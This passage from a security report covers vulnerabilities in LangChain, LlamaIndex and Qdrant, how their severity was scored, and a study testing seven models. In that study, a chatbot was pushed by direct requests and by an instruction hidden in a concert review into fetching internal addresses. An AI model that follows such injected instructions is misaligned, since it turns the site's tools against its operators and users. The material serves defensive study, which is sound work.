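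Cyata also found a way for an attacker who sees no output to obtain an environment variable. The loader would create objects only from classes on an allowlist, and most of those objects do nothing harmful when created. But one of them, a connector for Amazon's model service, sends a web request as soon as it is created. An attacker could choose the request's address and have the connector put an environment variable in a header.

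To execute code, an attacker also needed the application to render a template after loading it. The allowlist also included LangChain's class for prompt templates, which supports the Jinja2 format. Rendering a Jinja2 template (filling in its blanks) can run Python code, but the loader only built the template, so another part of the application had to render it. Cyata suspected that loading alone might be enough in some cases but hadn't found a way to do it. It is fair to call this a secret-stealing flaw that might lead to code execution in some applications.

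### The repair and its sequel

Cyata reported the flaw to LangChain on 4 December 2025, and the maintainers acknowledged the report the next day. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) dates the advisory to 23 December, a day earlier than Cyata's timeline does. The flaw had been in the code for about two and a half years. Its severity score was 9.3, and the $4,000 award was 32 times the most LangChain had previously paid through huntr.

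The fixed versions of langchain-core are 1.2.5 and 0.3.81. OSV's record lists only 0.3.81, so a scanner that uses only that record could miss a vulnerable 1.x version.

LangChain added the missing wrapper and changed three defaults. The loader now accepts fewer classes, no longer reads secrets from the environment and refuses Jinja2 templates. Developers can reverse each of the new defaults, which limit the damage if somebody finds another way to inject an object.

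The JavaScript version of LangChain had almost the same flaw, CVE-2025-68665. GCVE's *GHSA-R399-636X-V7F6* (2025) lists 1.1.8 and 0.3.80 as the fixed versions of its core package. LangChain stopped the loader from reading secrets from the environment and limited nested data to 50 levels, since deeper nesting could crash the program. It didn't add another allowlist because the loader could build only classes that the developer or LangChain had put in an import map, a list of available code.

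GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026), published in May, describes another way to attack the Python version. A mistake in how LangChain recognized its secret objects let some dictionaries avoid the new wrapper. Some older features, including the streaming and message-history features from the first advisory, had also kept a broader allowlist than they needed. The fixed versions are 0.3.85 and 1.3.3.

In this case the attacker sends structured data, such as JSON, to an application that passes it into LangChain without checking it. The attack does not depend on a model's output. An application that accepts only plain text from its users is unlikely to be exposed.

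What happened next resembles the repeated repairs to the Python filters, but LangChain has a better chance of fixing this problem completely, because it never needs to treat part of a model's reply as one of its own saved objects.

### Pickle files

The pickle flaws are simpler and potentially worse. LangChain's loader could build only approved classes, but loading a pickle file has no such limit. An attacker who supplies the file, or changes it before the program opens it, needs neither a model nor a later rendering step.

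Huntr accepted one such report for LangChain, CVE-2024-5998, and one for LlamaIndex, CVE-2025-3108. Each earned $125. The LlamaIndex vulnerability is in a class called JsonPickleSerializer. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Llama-Index-Core package* explains that the class tried to load data as a pickle first, so crafted data could run code on the server. The vulnerability affects versions 0.12.27 to 0.12.40.

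GitLab's entry classifies the LlamaIndex flaw as incomplete documentation, which is an odd label for remote code execution but makes some sense. JSON is a data format that can't run code by itself, so a developer who saw "Json" at the start of the class's name might not expect the loader to try pickle first.

None of the ten other LlamaIndex reports with "pickle" in their titles earned a bounty, which fits huntr's rule against pickle reports on local libraries. The rule is reasonable when developers load files they made themselves, but much less so when an application loads files from users or from a folder that other people can change.

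### A test of seven models

Most of these reports show what a program does with hostile model output, but not how often a model produces it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian discuss eight classic web flaws in applications that use language models, including SQL injection, but they measured how often models produce such output only for server-side request forgery. In this attack, someone gets a server to contact an address they can't reach directly. Huntr accepted a report of the same weakness in LangChain's request toolkit.

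The researchers built TicketOracle, a concert website with a chatbot whose only tool fetched any web address the model gave it. The server also had an administrative interface that accepted requests only from the same machine, so the chatbot's tool could reach it but an outsider couldn't directly.

In four direct attacks, the attacker asked the chatbot to probe a port, fetch private user records, delete data, or make a change that returned no visible response. In the fifth attack, the attacker hid an instruction in a concert review, and an innocent user asked about the concert. The researchers tried each attack ten times on each of seven models in April 2026. They also tested a version of the chatbot whose system prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse any others.

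| Model | Direct attacks that worked, out of 40 | Hidden instruction, ordinary prompt, out of 10 | Hidden instruction, stricter prompt, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stricter prompt stopped every direct attack. Its effect on the hidden instruction is harder to judge because Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also changed the attack for that test, adding a false claim that the private address was now permitted. They suggest that the stricter prompt made Llama more vulnerable, but either change could explain the rise from six to ten.

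The ten attempts also took place in a single conversation, so they weren't independent. Claude's refusals got shorter as the request was repeated, which suggests that earlier turns affected later ones. A score of ten out of ten is therefore weaker evidence about a model than the same score from ten separate conversations would be. For every attack except the one with no visible response, an attempt counted as a success only if the chatbot also repeated the result to the user, so the figures may miss some harmful requests that went through.

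The zero success rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude are encouraging, but the researchers didn't try to develop stronger attacks against these models. They also failed to reproduce techniques like Pedro and colleagues' on the newer models, where telling the model to ignore its previous instructions no longer worked reliably. They left a proper test of SQL injection for later work, so their success rates shouldn't be applied to GraphCypherQAChain or LlamaIndex's JSON engine.

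For TicketOracle, they recommend having the model supply only a concert's ID. The program would check the ID and build the web address itself, so even a fully manipulated model couldn't direct the tool to the administrative interface.

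## File access flaws in Qdrant and how severity was scored

Huntr issued three CVEs for Qdrant in 2024. All three involve snapshots, and an attacker can exploit them without a language model. A snapshot is a backup of a collection (a named set of items, such as the chunks of a company's documents) packed into one archive file. An administrator can upload a snapshot to restore lost data or copy a collection to another server.

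### What happens during an upload

The upload request names a collection in its web address and carries the archive, which has a file name of its own. In simplified form, the server then does this:

```
collection = name from the web address
path       = snapshots folder + collection + uploaded file's name
save(archive, path)
unpack(path)
load the unpacked data into collection
```

According to Qdrant's *Recover from uploaded snapshot*, uploading a snapshot overwrites any data the collection already has on that server and creates the collection if it doesn't exist. The server therefore can't block malicious uploads by accepting only the names of existing collections. The request can include a checksum to confirm that the archive arrived intact, but an attacker can calculate the correct one for a malicious archive.

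### Three ways out of the snapshots folder

CVE-2024-2221 is a path traversal flaw in how Qdrant handled the name of an uploaded file. If the name included a path to a parent folder, the server followed it. MITRE's *Path Traversal and Arbitrary File Upload Vulnerability in qdrant/qdrant* (2024) says this could overwrite any file on the server, though the operating system limits Qdrant to files it has permission to change. If the attacker replaces a program or a startup script, the machine may later run the attacker's version. Qdrant fixed the flaw in version 1.8.0, and Qdrant's *Releases* describes the change only as a "security patch for snapshot upload file name". The usual repair is to keep only the last part of the name or to have the server choose a new one.

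CVE-2024-3584 has the same effect through the collection name. A slash normally separates the parts of a web address, so the attacker writes the slashes in an encoded form, which the server later decodes. GitLab's *CVE-2024-3584* (2024) gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version. SentinelOne's *CVE-2024-3584* shows a code change that replaces the CollectionPath component with StrictCollectionPath, which restricts the characters a name can contain.

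An attacker can exploit CVE-2024-3829 even if both names are harmless, by putting a symbolic link (a small file that points to another location) inside the archive. Protect AI's *Arbitrary File Read and Write via Snapshot Recovery* (2024) describes two uses for the link. To read a private file, the attacker uploads an archive with a link to that file, then has Qdrant make a new snapshot of the restored collection. The new snapshot includes the private file. To write a file, the attacker gives the link one of the predictable folder names Qdrant uses while unpacking, so Qdrant writes the attacker's file wherever the link points.

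Miggo's *CVE-2024-3829* explains that the server used to unpack archives without checking what types of entries they contained. Since version 1.9.0, it has checked the entries first and refused anything except ordinary files and folders.

The 1.8.0 patch dealt only with the file name, so the other two flaws remained. The collection name, which came from a different part of the request, was also used in the path. Checking both names still wouldn't have stopped the malicious archive, because it causes damage after the server has saved it in the right folder.

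A fourth snapshot flaw, CVE-2024-3078, came from outside huntr. ORNL, a US national laboratory, hosts a copy of the patch, which works out the real location of a requested snapshot and refuses the request if that location is outside the snapshots folder. Qdrant already did this for snapshots of single collections, but its developers had overlooked full snapshots, which cover the whole database, and checked only that the file existed. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-3078* (2024) gives 1.8.3 as the fixed version.

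Some public records could mislead a company running an older server. The records for CVE-2024-3584 and CVE-2024-3829 list only 1.9.0-dev, a development build, as vulnerable. But Qdrant included both among the bug fixes in 1.9.0, which suggests that earlier releases had the flaws too. Miggo also attaches CVE-2024-3829 to qdrant-client, the Python package applications use to contact the server, although the server does the unpacking. A scanner that relied on this entry could flag the client and miss the server.

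### A log file anywhere on the disk

Another file flaw appeared in February 2026, this time in Qdrant's logging. The `/logger` endpoint (a web address for changing the logging settings) let a caller choose where Qdrant wrote its log. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-25628*, Qdrant did not check whether the caller had permission to write or whether the chosen file was in an allowed folder.

The attacker could only add lines to the end of a file this way, not replace it. According to Positive Technologies' *Qdrant · Qdrant · CVE-2026-25628*, requests that inject YAML, a format for configuration files, may still lead to remote code execution in some cases. The flaw doesn't affect Qdrant's cloud service.

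MITRE's *CVE-2026-25628* (2026) lists Qdrant versions from 1.9.3 up to, but not including, 1.16.0 as vulnerable. GitHub issued this CVE, not huntr. Read-only access was enough to exploit the flaw, which is worrying because a company might reasonably give a read-only key to a program it doesn't fully trust.

In June 2026, CVELogic's *qdrant CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (6)* listed six Qdrant CVEs. The five described here concern file paths, and the sixth appears to be a buffer overflow, which is a memory error.

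### Similar flaws in LangChain and LlamaIndex

LangChain and LlamaIndex have both had path traversal flaws, two of which were reported through huntr. CVE-2024-3571 was in LangChain's LocalFileStore, which saves each piece of data in a file named after its key. An attacker could use a crafted key to read or write files outside the store's folder. LangChain fixed this in version 0.0.353. CVE-2025-6209 was in a LlamaIndex function that prepares images for a model. The function opened any path it received, so an application that let users choose the path could expose other files. LlamaIndex fixed this in version 0.12.41.

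Two more LangChain flaws were reported outside huntr. One, CVE-2024-28088, affected the `load_chain` function, which was meant to fetch shared configurations only from LangChain's own GitHub repository. A crafted path could make it fetch them from someone else's repository, and an attacker could then use a malicious configuration to steal an API key or run code. Version 0.1.29 of langchain-core fixes the flaw.

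*LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026) describes the newer flaw, CVE-2026-34070. LangChain can load a prompt template from a configuration, which can name a separate file of examples. LangChain didn't check where that file was. On a website where people share templates, an attacker could publish a useful-looking one that named a file of the server's saved passwords as its examples. LangChain would open only JSON, YAML and plain text files, but Tokarev points out that credentials are often stored in those formats. LangChain fixed the flaw in langchain-core 1.2.22, almost four months after Tokarev's company, Cyera, reported it directly.

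An attacker can exploit all four without manipulating a model, but only through an application that passes outside text to the vulnerable function.

### Why one flaw scored both 9.8 and 7.5

Huntr scored CVE-2024-3584 at 9.8, which is critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it at 7.5, which is high. At LlamaIndex's bounty rates, that difference would have halved a researcher's payment. Enginsight's *CVE-2024-3584* lists the components of both scores:

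| Component | Huntr | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack route | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| Action needed from another user | None | None |
| Effect beyond the vulnerable component | No | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | None |
| Loss of integrity | High | High |
| Loss of availability | High | None |
| Score | 9.8 | 7.5 |

Huntr and NVD agree on how easily an attacker can reach the flaw, which adds 3.887 points to each score. The rest comes from the three kinds of loss: disclosure of data (confidentiality), unauthorized changes (integrity) and disruption of the service (availability). CVSS gives a high loss the value 0.56 and no loss the value 0, then combines them:

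```
impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability))

huntr:  6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.873
        5.873 + 3.887 = 9.760, rounded up to 9.8

NVD:    6.42 × (1 − 1 × 0.44 × 1) = 3.595
        3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, rounded up to 7.5
```

NVD seems to have scored only the flaw's direct effect, writing a file, while Huntr scored what an attacker could do next, such as taking over the server and reading everything on it. Under the CVSS specification, analysts should score the final outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve, so the disagreement is about how reliably a file write leads to a takeover.

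Whether huntr's or NVD's severity score fits better depends on how the server is set up. The example in the public record writes a file to the administrator's home folder, which suggests that the tested copy of Qdrant had administrator rights. On a server like that, huntr's score is reasonable. If Qdrant runs in a locked-down container where it can change little besides its own data, NVD's score is closer. Even then, it's hard to see why NVD rated the loss of availability as none, since an attacker could overwrite files the database needs.

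NVD's scores for similar flaws don't follow an obvious pattern either. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-2221* lists a score of 9.8, apparently from NVD, for the file-name flaw, though that flaw also lets an attacker write files through the same endpoint. For the symbolic links, Aqua Security's *CVE-2024-3829* (2024) lists an NVD score of 9.1. NVD rated the loss of confidentiality as high, which makes sense because the links can expose private files. INCIBE lists CVE-2024-3078 at 5.5, while cve.yack.one's *CVE-2024-3078* (2024) lists an NVD score of 9.8.

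Scores can also change long after a fix. The history in cve-old.yack.one's *CVE-2024-3584* shows the listed score dropping from 9.8 to 7.5 on 10 July 2025, more than a year after publication. A company that immediately repairs only critical flaws might have delayed fixing this one if it had checked the score after the change.

### Who can reach the server

Both scores for CVE-2024-3584 are based on an attacker who can reach Qdrant over a network without logging in. SentinelOne says the upload endpoint required no authentication in default deployments, so this is accurate for a default installation exposed to the internet. Anyone who finds such a server can already overwrite its collections with an ordinary upload, but the flaw extends the damage from the database to the rest of the machine.

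In a well-designed chatbot, only the application contacts Qdrant, using an API key. An outsider would have to get inside the company's network or take over another program there before reaching Qdrant.

If the server requires a key and an attacker therefore needs an ordinary account, CVSS's "privileges required" goes from none to low, which lowers huntr's score from 9.8 to 8.8 and NVD's from 7.5 to 6.5. Public databases don't make this adjustment for individual companies, so each company has to make its own. A key helps only if the server checks the key's permissions, and the `/logger` endpoint accepted read-only keys.

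Qdrant 1.9.0 added role-based access, which gives different callers different permissions. SentinelOne also recommends running Qdrant without administrator rights and making most of the server's files read-only. These precautions limit the damage from both known and undiscovered path flaws.

### Evidence of attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will attempt to exploit a flaw somewhere in the next 30 days, which CVSS doesn't measure. Exploit Intel's copy from May 2026 gives CVE-2024-2221 an EPSS score of 25.5%, higher than about 96% of scored flaws. By August, OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-2221* (2024) listed it at 1.8%. The flaw was more than two years old and hadn't changed, so the drop must reflect new data or a change in the prediction model. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-3584* (2024) and *CVE-2024-3829* (2024) both give scores below 1%. The `/logger` flaw's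 score was 0.024% in April 2026, according to GCVE (2026).

EPSS is useful for deciding which of several hundred flaws to fix first. But it is a forecast for the internet as a whole, so a company can't use it to determine whether its own server is exposed, and a high score doesn't mean that an attack has happened.

According to OpenCVE, none of the three Qdrant flaws reported through huntr is in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In July 2024, CISA recorded a public proof of concept for CVE-2024-2221 and judged that attackers could automate the attack, but it recorded no exploitation.

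There appear to be no publicly confirmed attacks using any LangChain, LlamaIndex or Qdrant CVE. This is somewhat reassuring for Qdrant, though companies often keep break-ins private. It is less reassuring for LangChain and LlamaIndex, because an investigator may blame the attacked application without identifying the library inside it. In September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers had exploited CVE-2026-0768 in Langflow, a related tool for building AI applications.

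### How typical these flaws are

Most vulnerabilities in the wider AI software ecosystem are also ordinary software flaws. In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects, including model servers, training tools, vector databases and chat interfaces. They gathered 4,157 records from seven sources, removed old, irrelevant and duplicate ones, and read the remaining 597 by hand. Two researchers labelled each cause, and a third settled disagreements.

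Of the 529 vulnerabilities, 431 (81.5%) were classed as traditional and 98 (18.5%) as specific to LLM systems. Path traversal was the largest traditional group, with 121 cases. Vector databases accounted for only eight vulnerabilities, across three projects.

The 18.5% includes 28 cases of unsafe deserialization when loading model files, which can happen before a model produces any output, so it isn't the share caused by trusting model output. Only 24 of the 529 vulnerabilities, or 4.5%, came from failing to check model output. The equivalent share of LangChain and LlamaIndex CVEs on huntr's pages was about a quarter, probably because these libraries exist to pass model output to other code. The two figures aren't independent, since 348 of the 529 vulnerabilities came from huntr and so had to meet its acceptance rules.

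Wang and colleagues also examined 63,243 AI services reachable over the internet and found that 45.6% had at least one remotely exploitable vulnerability. But Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify accounted for over 90% of the vulnerable services, so the figure is weak evidence about Qdrant.

For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms related to language models and found 295 advisories. Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 cases, and path traversal had 18. They found no new kind of coding mistake specific to language models.

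They then randomly sampled 100 advisories on packages that were definitely or possibly built for language models. Two researchers labeled these using the Top 10 risks for LLM applications from OWASP, a software security organization, and an advisory could have more than one label. They labeled 44% as supply chain risks, 20% as excessive agency (giving a model too much freedom or permission) and 18% as prompt injection.

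These results are consistent with Wang and colleagues' 18.5%, because the two studies classify different things. The coding mistake in CVE-2024-8309, the GraphCypherQAChain flaw, is SQL injection, but Wang and colleagues count the flaw as specific to LLM systems because the attacker works through a model. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether an attack works through a model, so Shifat and colleagues had to read the advisories to find out.
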